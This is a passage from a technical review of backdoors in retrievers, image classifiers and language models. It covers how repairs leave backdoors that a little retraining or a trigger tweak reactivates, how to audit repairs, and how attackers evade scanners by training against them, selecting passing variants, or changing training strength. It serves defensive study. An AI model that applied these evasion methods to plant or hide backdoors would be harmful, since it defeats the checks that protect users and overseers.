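Suppose a triggered query scores 5 with a planted passage, 3 with the correct one and 1 with an ordinary negative. In a search, the planted passage ranks first. If the training example contains only the other two passages, the loss is only 0.13, so training on this query changes the model very little. If the planted passage is included as a negative, the loss is 2.14 and the planted passage's softmax probability is 0.87, so training strongly lowers its score.

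This suggests that the choice of negatives may matter more than the number of clean pairs. Some teams find hard negatives by running their current retriever over their own collection and taking highly ranked passages that do not answer the question. If a query happens to contain the trigger, these negatives could include planted passages. BM25 would find planted passages only if they shared words with the query, and a public training set would probably not contain them at all. Mining the collection would still miss passages that an attacker adds after training. The case for this method is also inferred from the loss, not from experimental results.

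Larger updates to the network may remove more of a backdoor, but they put the retriever's general ability at risk. BadEncoder's low rates after full fine-tuning suggest that an ordinary backdoor is more likely to fade when every layer is updated. Freezing layers, or mixing in old data to protect existing skills, left P-Trojan fully active. A higher learning rate also removed somewhat more of the backdoors in the BERT classifiers that Chapagain's team tested. However, DeferBad can exploit both partial and full updates. In a retriever with two encoders, fine-tuning only the question encoder leaves the planted passages' embeddings unchanged, so the backdoor fades only if triggered questions move away from them.

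Direct measurements on retrievers are scarce. Xu, Hua and Xiao tried to repair only an ordinary backdoor, using a single set of clean pairs. Long and colleagues varied the victim's training in more detail, but they started from poisoned pairs, so their experiments do not show how fine-tuning on clean pairs affects a finished backdoor. TransTroj, DeferBad and BadBone were tested on image models, and P-Trojan and PersistBD on models that generate text. A retriever's contrastive loss could make such backdoors easier or harder to preserve, depending largely on the negatives.

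## Testing whether a repair removed the backdoor

A repair is usually judged to have worked if the attack success rate is low. For a retriever, this rate measures only how often a planted passage reaches the top k results, so it can fall to zero while much of the backdoor remains. Suppose a triggered query and the planted passage have a cosine similarity of 0.80, where a clean retriever would give them 0.20, and a passage needs 0.62 to enter the top five. If a repair lowers the similarity from 0.80 to 0.60, the passage drops out of the top five and the attack fails. But the repair has undone only a third of the increase the backdoor caused, and a slight change to the model could return the passage to the top five.

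Classifiers have the same problem, because a triggered input gets the attacker's label only if that label outscores all the others. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers with backdoors that weren't trained to survive repair.

### Retraining with a few triggered samples

If a repair has removed a backdoor, the repaired model should relearn it about as slowly as a clean model learns it for the first time. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) test this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They train the repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and then measure attack success.

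Two other models get the same retraining for comparison. One is a clean model, which shows how much of the backdoor the retraining itself teaches. The other is a backdoored model that the team repaired by fine-tuning it on images containing the true trigger, with correct labels. A real defender could not do this, but it shows what a thorough repair looks like.

The number of triggered images has to be very small. On CIFAR-10, the team used one to ten, depending on the attack, because with more, the clean model would have learned the backdoor too. Ten images with the BadNets patch were enough to cause this.

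The table shows attack success after repair and then after retraining, for ResNet-18 networks originally trained with the trigger in 5% of images. Blended mixes a noise pattern into the whole image, SSBA uses a different faint pattern for each image, and the label-consistent attack keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images. Feature shift tuning resets the classifier's last layer and fine-tunes the network. The trigger inversion method reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

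| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.57% → 0.20% | 0.90% → 8.12% | 0.61% → 1.26% | 0.81% → 1.33% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 0.94% → 1.08% | 3.37% → 4.93% | 0.53% → 2.47% | 0.52% → 0.41% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.24% → 100% | 0.30% → 54.93% | 0.44% → 82.74% | 0.92% → 97.92% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.78% → 100% | 0.81% → 99.87% | 0.63% → 85.53% | 0.41% → 90.36% |
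| Trigger inversion | 1.08% → 100% | 0.00% → 99.80% | 2.46% → 68.57% | 2.64% → 99.97% |

The most striking results are in the Blended column, where a single triggered image among the 1,000 restored the backdoor almost completely in two of the repaired models. Across all the settings tested, models repaired by adversarial neuron pruning regained about 82% attack success on average, and those repaired by feature shift tuning about 85%. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed.

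Backdoors did not always return fully. When the Blended trigger was in only 1% of the original training images, the pruned model's attack success rate stayed at 0.82% after retraining. After one of the other repairs, BadNets returned to 100% in ResNet-18 but only to 18% in the larger ResNet-50.

An attacker usually cannot retrain a model that someone else is running, so the test mainly measures what the repair left behind. But an operator who keeps training a repaired retriever on scraped pairs might unknowingly include a few poisoned ones. A number too small to harm a clean retriever could be enough to restore the backdoor.

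Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the weights. They trained a small network to imitate the effect of retraining by adding a faint pattern to each triggered image. This raised attack success on repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on a clean model. An earlier version had also fooled clean models, so the team penalized the network for succeeding on the model repaired with the true trigger, which stood in for a clean one. Patterns made for one repair method worked less well on models repaired by other methods, succeeding 32% of the time on average.

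*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies a similar retraining test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also accepts images. After fine-pruning or channel Lipschitz pruning, retraining on just 50 triggered samples restored a high attack success rate. The backdoor returned much more slowly after the paper's own repair, OrthoPurify, which removes certain directions from the weights. The comparison has no clean model, so it does not show how much of the backdoor the repaired models learned from scratch during retraining.

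### The path back to the backdoored weights

To explain why backdoors return so easily, Min's team mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

W₀ is the backdoored weights and W₁ the repaired ones. Setting t = 1 gives the repaired model, and lower values move it back towards the backdoored one. The team calls these mixtures the backdoor-connected path. For most repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For the repair that used the true trigger, attack success was still 2% or less past that point, and the backdoor returned only when the backdoored weights made up more than 80%.

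The team concludes that ordinary repairs stop too early. They reduce the attack's success rate to nearly zero but leave the weights close to the region where the backdoor works, and a little retraining moves the weights back into that region.

Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the weights further along the path. It uses the trigger inversion method to make imitation triggered images, gives them correct labels and mixes them with clean images. Once the model classifies all of these correctly, ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct. Path-Aware Minimization therefore computes each gradient at a point shifted back towards the backdoored weights, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies it to the current weights:

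$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}\right)$$

L is the loss on the mixed images, η is the learning rate, and ρ is the length of the shift. The shifted model still makes mistakes on the imitation triggers, so training continues to move the weights away from the backdoor.

In the ResNet-18 setting of the table above, models repaired this way had an average attack success rate of 2.24% after repair and 4.55% after retraining. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset with 200 classes, the attack success rate after retraining averaged 7.48%, and the repair lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

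The length of the shift, set by ρ, strongly affects how far the backdoor returns. With ρ at 0.1, the Blended backdoor returned to 33% after retraining, compared with 2.69% at 0.5. The team used 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a real defender does not know which attack to prepare for. The team suggests choosing ρ so that accuracy stays above a set floor, such as 92%.

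A later comparison was much less favourable. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran the retraining test on ten attacks, again with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. One attack, Refool, has a trigger that looks like a reflection in glass. The table includes the paper's own repair, BI-BAU, in the version that doesn't require knowing the attacker's target class.

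| Repair | Clean accuracy, average | Attack success after repair, average | After retraining, average | After retraining, BadNets | After retraining, Refool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the true trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% | 0.00% | 70.80% |
| Trigger inversion | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% | 88.60% | 88.70% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% | 3.60% | 75.00% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% | 58.10% | 82.50% |
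| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% | 3.60% | 11.60% |

BI-BAU lowered accuracy by about six points, from 90.32% without any repair. It makes altered images that the backdoored model assigns to the attacker's class, although their content is still recognisable, and trains the model to label them correctly. These images stand in for the triggered images, which a defender does not have. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute the weak results of Path-Aware Minimization to its imitation triggers, which are poor imitations when the real trigger resembles ordinary image features. Many retriever triggers are of this kind.

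That explanation does not account for BadNets, whose trigger is a simple patch. After Path-Aware Minimization and retraining, BadNets succeeded 58.10% of the time here but 3.90% in Min's study. After adversarial neuron pruning, it succeeded far less often here, 3.60% of the time compared with 100% in Min's study. Differences in how the teams set up the attacks and repairs probably explain part of these gaps, as with the conflicting results for pruning BadNets models.

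In the Refool column, even the model repaired with the true trigger returned to 70.80%. The backdoor may have survived that repair, or the model may have learned it again during retraining. The results table has no clean model retrained on Refool, so it cannot show which happened.

### Comparing the neurons' responses

Another way to test a repair is to check whether neurons still respond to the trigger as they did before it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measure this with the backdoor existence coefficient. Computing it requires the backdoored model, the repaired model, a clean model and a set of triggered inputs.

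The calculation starts by picking out the neurons in each layer of A that respond most to the trigger, using the trigger-activated change that Zheng and colleagues defined. It then runs the triggered inputs through all three models and compares the activations of those neurons. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way relative to one another. If S is this similarity in layer l, and N is the number of layers, the coefficient is:

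$$\rho_{\text{BEC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

The coefficient subtracts the clean model's similarity because even a clean network shares some responses with the backdoored one. Suppose that in one layer, the repaired model has a similarity of 0.9 with the backdoored model, and the clean model has 0.3. The backdoored model's similarity with itself is 1, so the layer contributes (0.9 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one.

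A coefficient near 1 with an attack success rate near 0 means the trigger still produces nearly the same activity inside the network but no longer changes the answer. The clearest case was feature shift tuning, which left attack success at 2.40% on average but had a high coefficient. Because it resets the last layer, it can cut the connection between the backdoor neurons and the output while leaving those neurons largely intact. This would also explain why such models regain the backdoor so quickly in Min's test, since retraining only has to rebuild the connection.

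In the image classifiers that Zhu, Liang and Wu tested, the coefficient generally stayed well above zero even when the attack rarely succeeded. It was lower for repairs that resemble adversarial training, in which the model is trained on inputs altered to mislead it. For most attacks, the backdoor was easier to reactivate in models with higher coefficients.

A small change to the trigger can reactivate a backdoor after a repair, without any change to the model. Across seven attacks and six repairs on CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 17% with the original trigger. With the altered trigger, it averaged 94% when the attacker could see the model's weights and 60% when the attacker could see only its output scores.

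The results were similar on CLIP, which works more like a retriever. Ordinary fine-tuning had reduced average attack success from 93% to 57%, but the altered triggers raised it to 92%. CleanCLIP, a repair designed for such models, had reduced it to 27%, but the altered triggers raised it to 80%.

These figures overstate how much of the backdoors remained, because optimised changes to an input can mislead clean models too. Averaged over four combinations of image set and network, the altered triggers worked 79% of the time on repaired models and 62% on clean ones. The 17-point difference is better evidence of a remaining backdoor than the 79% alone.

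### Testing a repair without the attacker's trigger

Both tests require the trigger. The existence coefficient also requires a clean counterpart of the model, and an operator who had one would not need to repair the suspect model. Someone who has downloaded a suspect retriever normally has neither the trigger nor a clean counterpart, so they cannot use these tests to check whether a repair cleaned that model.

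An auditor can assess a repair method by planting a backdoor in a trusted retriever, repairing the retriever, and running the retraining test with the known trigger. If the backdoor comes back, the method is a poor choice for the suspect model. If it does not, the method has removed one backdoor of a known kind, but any backdoor in the suspect model may behave differently. Published results vary greatly even between well-known attacks on the same type of network. An attacker can also plan for a popular repair, as the backdoors trained to persist show.

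An auditor might instead plant a backdoor in the suspect model, hoping that removing it will also remove the hidden one. Xu, Hua and Xiao tried this on a text retriever by adapting BPO, a repair for image models that plants a backdoor and then trains it away. In a check on 512 training pairs, the planted backdoor's target document won 100% of the time after planting and 0% after removal.

The original backdoor survived the repair. On HotpotQA, its trigger lowered the agent's F1 score to 28.07 before the repair and to 25.99 after it, while the score on clean questions was about 56 after the repair. Removing the planted backdoor therefore did not help against the original one. However, the repair used the planted trigger, which made the task easier than finding and removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger. A repair that removed the planted backdoor without being given its trigger would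 be better evidence, but still indirect.

A trigger recovered by a scan is also an imperfect substitute for the real trigger when testing a repair. Min and colleagues found that repairs based on reconstructed triggers left much of the backdoor in place, and a test that uses the same reconstructed trigger could miss what the repair left behind.

### Copying the encoder into fresh weights

If repaired weights stay too close to the backdoored ones, the operator can discard them and use distillation instead. The operator trains a new network, the student, to match the suspect encoder, its teacher, on clean inputs, and keeps only the student. The student should then be unlikely to copy a trigger that never occurs in those inputs.

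Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tested distillation on image encoders with two kinds of backdoor. On average, it cut attack success from 80.87% to 27.51% and accuracy by 6.35 points. A student that starts as a copy of the backdoored teacher keeps its accuracy but probably its backdoor as well, while one that starts as an untrained network doesn't inherit the backdoor through its weights but ends up less accurate. The best results came from an untrained network that the team first trained on the defender's own clean data. Fine-tuning the teacher before distillation also helped.

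Some of the same researchers then developed MIMIC, which starts from random weights. In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave it 2,000 clean images, 4% of the encoder's original training data. The table shows averages over six combinations of training images and later tasks. BASSL plants its backdoor by poisoning the encoder's training images.

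| Repair | BadEncoder, attack success | BadEncoder, accuracy | BASSL, attack success | BASSL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.67% | 76.30% | 50.68% | 72.92% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 17.54% | 68.17% | 16.94% | 70.37% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 32.49% | 69.29% | 13.74% | 70.70% |
| MIMIC | 8.14% | 76.77% | 9.84% | 74.46% |

Attack success rates after repair may be close to those of a clean model. On some tasks, 10% to 20% of triggered images still got the attacker's label after MIMIC, and the team reports similar rates for classifiers with no backdoor.

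A student trained from fresh weights still had an attack success rate of 69.04% when it learned mainly by matching the teacher's embeddings. The team thinks that copying the complete embedding also copies backdoor behaviour. The trigger was a white square covering about a tenth of a small picture, so similar bright areas in ordinary images may also have helped transfer this behaviour. MIMIC adds a loss that trains the student to focus on the same parts of each image as the teacher. The loss gives the most weight to the later layers, whose activity is most closely related to the final embedding on clean images.

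The effect on accuracy is less clear than the averages suggest. With BadEncoder, accuracy rose by about seven points on house numbers and fell by two to four points on the other tasks. The team also reports what MIMIC does to clean encoders, which matters to an operator who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. But the three accuracy figures for clean encoders after MIMIC match those for the backdoored encoder to two decimal places. One table may have repeated the other, so it remains uncertain how much accuracy a clean encoder loses.

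Distillation can also copy a backdoor whose trigger occurs naturally in clean data, as Lee and colleagues showed with image patterns. A retriever backdoor triggered by the word "author" could spread the same way, through ordinary queries that contain the word.

An operator could reduce this risk by starting the student from the official release of the underlying language model and also training it on correct question-passage pairs. But the more the student relies on those pairs, the closer this comes to training a new retriever, which the operator meant to avoid by downloading one.

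Han, Sun and colleagues did not run the retraining test on their distilled student encoders. Min's explanation for reactivation should apply less to a network that starts from random weights, because its weights were never close to the backdoored ones. But the 69.04% result shows that a backdoor can pass through the embeddings, so distilled encoders need the test too.

### A proposed retraining test for retrievers

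No published work appears to have run the retraining test on a dense retriever, so the procedure below is a proposal adapted from Min's method. Nobody has established how well it works.

The auditor plants a backdoor in a copy of a trusted retriever from the same family as the suspect one, and keeps the original as the clean model. The auditor then applies the repair being tested to one version of the backdoored copy. The auditor repairs another version using the true trigger, by training it to match triggered queries to their correct passages, with planted passages as negatives.

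The auditor then retrains all three models on the same 1,000 question-passage pairs, with the same negatives and number of epochs. In a few of the pairs, the question carries the trigger and a planted passage replaces the correct one. To choose how many of these pairs to use, the auditor tries increasing numbers on the clean model and keeps the largest that doesn't noticeably raise its attack success. The auditor has to repeat this calibration for each kind of trigger, because a clean retriever may learn to link a single word with one passage much faster than grammar errors with thousands of passages.

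If the backdoor uses many planted passages, the auditor should split them into two groups, retrain on one, and count only the other in the search results. Otherwise, the retraining could teach the model to favour the passages it has just seen. After retraining, the auditor re-encodes the collection with each model and measures how many new triggered queries bring a planted passage into the top k.

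The result can be expressed as the share of the backdoor that came back:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{clean}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{clean}}}$$

A_repaired and A_clean are the top-k success rates of the repaired and clean models after retraining, and A_original is that of the backdoored model before repair. If A_repaired is 60%, A_clean is 6% and A_original is 90%, then R is (60 − 6) / (90 − 6), or 0.64, so the repair mostly hid the backdoor. Calculated from Min's figures for Blended, R is 0.51 after adversarial neuron pruning and just below zero after Path-Aware Minimization.

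A small R is good evidence only if the test can detect a backdoor that a repair has hidden. The auditor can check this by including a deliberately weak repair, such as brief clean fine-tuning that stops as soon as top-k success is low. If the backdoor does not return in that model either, the retraining may be too mild to reveal a hidden backdoor. If it returns strongly in the model repaired with the true trigger, as Refool did, the retraining may be too strong.

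With 500 triggered queries, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so sampling error should not hide a large return of the backdoor. The choice of the few triggered pairs used for retraining could matter more, so the auditor should repeat the retraining with different pairs. Min and colleagues averaged their results over three runs.

With a retriever, the auditor can also measure similarity for passages ranked outside the top k. Besides top-k success, the auditor can record the average cosine between triggered queries and planted passages before and after the repair, and compare it with the clean model's. In the example at the start of this section, the average would be 0.60 after the repair, compared with 0.20 for a clean retriever, so the auditor could detect the remaining backdoor without any retraining.

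## What a passed scan is worth

A clean scan is reassuring only if the scanner would probably have flagged a backdoored model. How reassuring it should be depends on the share of candidate models that have a backdoor, the share of backdoored models the scanner flags (its catch rate), and the share of clean models it flags by mistake (its false-alarm rate).

### From a verdict to a risk

Suppose 1% of candidate models have a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody knows the true share on public hubs. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor and 9,900 would be clean, and the scanner would pass 9,405 of the clean ones.

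If the scanner catches 95% of the backdoors, 5 backdoored models also pass. The risk that a passed model has a backdoor is then 5 in 9,410, or about 0.05%, which is nearly twenty times lower than before the scan. If attackers built their backdoors to evade this scanner and it catches only 20% of them, 80 pass. The risk is then 80 in 9,485, or about 0.84%, which is about a sixth lower than before the scan.

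The same calculation works for any starting risk if it is written in odds (backdoored models to clean ones):

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

Here d is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The fraction is 0.053 in the first case and 0.84 in the second, so a pass would lower a starting risk of 10% to about 0.6% or 8.6%, respectively. When d equals f, a pass does not change the risk. When an attack always evades the scanner, d is zero and a pass slightly raises the risk, from 1% to 1.05%, because the scanner has removed some clean models and no backdoored ones.

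Even with the 95% catch rate, a flagged model is probably clean, because only 95 of the 590 flagged models (16%) have a backdoor. An operator who can easily choose another retriever still loses little by rejecting a clean one.

The operator usually doesn't know whether an attacker designed a backdoor to evade the scanner. Suppose one backdoor in ten was designed that way. Out of 100 backdoors, 4.5 of the 90 ordinary ones and 8 of the 10 defence-aware ones pass on average, so the risk after a pass is 0.13%. Nearly two thirds of the backdoors that pass are defence-aware, and a second, similar scanner may catch few of them.

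### What ordinary queries can rule out

An operator can also run many queries and look for suspicious results. If a backdoor fires on a share p of ordinary queries, the chance of seeing no incident in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and 3,000 queries, that chance is about 5%. An operator who sees no incident in 3,000 queries can therefore be 95% confident that the firing rate is below about 0.1%. In general, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

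This is a fairly strong test for triggers that users type in ordinary queries. Each trigger word that Li and colleagues used against a code retriever occurs in at least 6% of queries, so at least 180 or so of 3,000 queries would contain it. Their attack put a planted snippet in the top five results for at least 37% of triggered queries, which would be more than 60 of those 180. The word "author" would appear about 24 times at its TriviaQA frequency. But the test works only if the planted passages are in the collection at the time and the tester notices that something is wrong with them.

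Testing with ordinary queries will not reveal a trigger that ordinary users never type, no matter how many queries are run. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 900 million two-word triggers, so 3,000 random guesses have a 1 in 300,000 chance of including the right one. Trying all of them at 1,000 queries per second would take a little over ten days, but trying every three-word trigger would take more than 850 years. Searching through word combinations would also miss triggers that are not specific words, such as grammar errors or writing style.

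Hughes and colleagues tried a search of this kind on language models. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, plus the true trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour the attacker wanted. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. A real search would do worse, because the team had put the trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. Whoever ran a real search would also have to know which behaviour to look for.

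Tokens other than the trigger often worked too. In one model the team had trained to stop refusing harmful requests, the trigger ranked only 345th. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract of the same study, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

Some backdoors also respond to inputs the attacker didn't intend as triggers. The team trained one backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. A retriever backdoor with the same flaw would fire on a larger number of ordinary queries.

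### Why published detection rates are too high

An operator needs to know how often a scan catches the backdoors attackers choose on the kind of model being scanned, but a published catch rate is an average over backdoors that researchers planted.

How much a passed scan is worth depends heavily on the kind of model. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, spent several years developing detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results, including the finding that a technique that works for images often fails for language. Methods that look for anomalies in the weights did best on smaller models when the defender had reference models, and much worse on large ones. The programme also found accidental triggers in clean models, as AMDET's developers did in CLIP.

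Whether a scan catches a backdoor also depends on how the attacker trained it, as Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) showed for text classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. Existing benchmarks use a wide variety of triggers but only typical training settings. Those settings make backdoors effective and quick to train, but an attacker cares more about passing the scan.

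Yan and colleagues tested three scanners. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion. The third is a classifier trained on 100 example models to detect backdoors from simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean and the maximum. On a standard set of 140 models from TrojAI, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models and the other two detected 69% each. PICCOLO wrongly flagged 4% of the clean models, DBS flagged 17%, and the classifier flagged none.

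The team then trained backdoors in three ways. Ordinary training used typical settings, and conservative training used less poisoned data and smaller weight updates. Both stopped once the trigger worked reliably. Aggressive training used larger updates and continued long after that point. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each scanner caught. The Llama models classified film reviews, with a rare word as the trigger, while the others detected hate speech, with a sentence as the trigger.

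| Model | Scanner | Ordinary training | Conservative training | Aggressive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base | DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Electra-Base | PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base | Weight classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large | PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Weight classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Weight classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |

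All these backdoors still worked at least 90% of the time. In the main experiments, on RoBERTa-Base, conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and scanner. But in the hate-speech models, DBS caught most backdoors triggered by a single rare word, regardless of how the team had trained them, probably because such a trigger is easy to reconstruct.

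Conservative and aggressive training defeat trigger inversion for different reasons. The search reports a backdoor only if its loss gets low enough. In one conservatively trained model, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a search could reach the trigger and still not report it. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar inputs, so the search has no gradient to follow. Aggressive training also changes the weights so much that they no longer resemble the backdoored examples the weight classifier was trained on.

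For the Llama models, if the false-alarm rate is 5%, a passed scan lowers a 1% risk of a backdoor to 0.24% after ordinary training, but only to 0.98% after aggressive training. The attacker did not need to know anything about the scanner.

### Training against a public scanner

An attacker who does have a copy of the scanner can go further. MNTD, a scanner from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), feeds a suspect model ten specially tuned inputs and passes the outputs to a classifier. The developers had trained this classifier on about 4,000 small models, half of them backdoored. It gives each suspect model a score, which the attacker can add to the loss when training the backdoor:

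$$L = L_{\text{train}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{scan}}$$

L_train is low when the model does what the attacker wants on clean and triggered inputs. L_scan is high when the scanner rates the model as likely backdoored, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the scanner is a neural network, the attacker can calculate which weight changes lower L_scan. In the developers' tests, such models always evaded MNTD, with negligible loss of accuracy and attack success. *Game of Trojans* (2024) describes a similar attack on detectors that examine a model's outputs. The attacker repeatedly retrains the model with the detector in the training loop.

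MNTD's developers found a countermeasure that restored most of the scanner's ability. For each scan, the defender can draw the classifier's weights at random, keep them secret, and tune the ten inputs to suit them. An attacker can then train only against a different random draw. The developers tested this version on nine tasks with images, speech, electricity-meter data and text. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, was between 76% and 97% on attacks built to evade it and between 84% and nearly 100% on ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50%.

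An attacker can also train many variants of a backdoored model, check each with a public scanner, and release one that passes, using only the scanner's pass or fail results. If each variant has an independent 5% chance of passing, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average, and 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one passing. A scan like DECREE takes seconds, so most of the work is in training the variants.

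If the operator then repeats exactly the same scan, it will not catch this attacker's model, whatever the published catch rate. That rate only determines how many attempts the attacker needed. A scan with a different random starting point or different queries may still catch the model if it passed the first time by luck. The attacker can guard against this by scanning each variant several times and choosing one that passes consistently.

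Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors without targeting any particular scanner. Ordinary backdoor training changes a language model's internal activations on clean inputs, and a defender with the original model could detect the change. The team therefore trained each model to give the attacker's response to the trigger while keeping its activations and outputs on clean inputs close to those of a frozen copy of the original.

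This worked for some backdoors but made others much less reliable. For backdoors that made answers negative in tone, the trigger worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-weight models, where training failed. For backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, it worked about 9% of the time, compared with about 39% without the matching. The 8-billion-weight models lost much of their general ability, scoring 25% on a common-sense benchmark where a clean model scored about 78%. The method also roughly doubled the computation needed.

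The team reports no scanner results for these backdoors, so the experiment measures what the attacker gives up to hide a backdoor, but not how well the hiding works. Hughes, Xing and colleagues write in a LessWrong post that the models matched clean activations on poisoned samples, whereas the paper's loss matches them on clean examples. The paper's version makes more sense, because a model that fully matched the clean one on triggered inputs would have no backdoor. Matching on clean inputs also wouldn't necessarily stop a scanner that searches for the trigger.

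Someone attacking a retriever could do the same with a drift penalty like the one Dai and colleagues used. The main drawback would probably depend on how far triggered queries have to move.

### Hiding from several scanners at once

Using several scanners can help a defender because an attacker has to evade all of them. How much it helps depends on whether the scanners miss the same backdoors. Two scanners that each miss 20% of backdoored models would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they missed the same models.

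Results from Yan and colleagues give a rough test of whether using several scanners helps. After conservative training on Electra-Base, the three scanners caught 17%, 22% and 0% of the backdoors, so together they caught at most 39%. After ordinary training, PICCOLO alone had caught them all. One simple change in training had therefore weakened all three scanners at once. Using several scanners clearly helped on RoBERTa-Large, however. The weight classifier still caught 89% of the conservatively trained backdoors there, and PICCOLO caught 57% of the aggressively trained ones, all of which the weight classifier missed.

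Each added scanner also brings false alarms. If these three had the same false-alarm rates as on the TrojAI models, together they would flag 17% to 21% of clean models. Even with the most favourable overlap, passing all three would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.74% for the conservatively trained Electra models.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports a competition that provides the best evidence for the defenders. In one track, teams built backdoors in small image classifiers to evade three known detectors. The score was the highest AUC among the three, which was 94 for standard backdoors and about 50, the level of guessing, for the best entries. Part of that drop came from a flaw in the scoring, which rewarded teams for pushing two of the detectors below 50, where reversing their outputs would have worked better than chance. But MNTD, one of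 the three detectors, also fell to chance, even though the organisers had trained it on the submitted models.

The organisers then used one of the best attacks to make 500 backdoored networks, mixed them with 500 clean ones and asked teams to tell them apart. Three established scanners scored between 49 and 60. The top three teams scored between 99.7 and 100, and one of the two perfect scores came from a classifier that read the network's weights directly. The attack had hidden the backdoors from the known detectors but left clear traces in the weights.

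This result is encouraging, but the defenders knew that all the backdoors came from one method, and they had labelled examples to train a classifier on, which someone with a single downloaded retriever does not have. The attackers also had no chance to respond to the detectors. The winner of the main detection track scored 99.98 using simple statistics of each layer's weights. Yan's weight classifier is based on that method, and aggressive training cut its catch rate to between 0% and 7% in the table above.

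Evidence from other attacks is mixed. DRUPE hid two traces at once and lost little attack success, but VenomRACG did not clearly escape even clustering. In the comparison of 12 attacks and 17 defences, every attack failed against at least one repair until the team built Grond. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) arranges detectors for language models in successive levels and examines what an attacker has to give up to pass each one. Its hardened attack passed the first two levels, which check the model's outputs and its final layer respectively. Hiding from more checks does seem to get harder, but no study appears to have measured how fast the difficulty rises for a retriever.

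### Testing a scanner fairly

A fair test of a scanner should estimate how often it catches backdoors designed to evade it. Testers should build these backdoors both by adding the scanner's score to the training loss and by selecting variants that pass the scan. They should count only backdoors that still work, and record how much evading the scanner reduced attack success and ordinary accuracy. A scanner is still useful if it misses only backdoors whose triggers have almost stopped working.

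The test should also vary how strongly the backdoors are trained, from barely working to heavily overtrained. For retrievers, it would make sense to vary the negatives, the number of planted passages and the kind of trigger too, since these affect how well the attacks work and what traces they leave.

The clean models in the test need the same kind of fine-tuning as the backdoored ones. Otherwise, a scanner could score well by detecting any fine-tuning, and would then flag most of the clean retrievers on a public hub. For each backdoored configuration, Hughes and colleagues trained a matching clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. A retriever test could do the same, keeping the base model, the training pairs and the choice of negatives unchanged.

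Some attacks should stay hidden from the scanner's developers until the final test, to measure how well the scanner detects unfamiliar attacks. The scanner MNTD had an AUC of at least 89% on trigger shapes absent from its training, and between 81% and 90% on new types of network. But attackers who trained against MNTD always evaded it, so hidden attacks cannot replace attacks that target the scanner.

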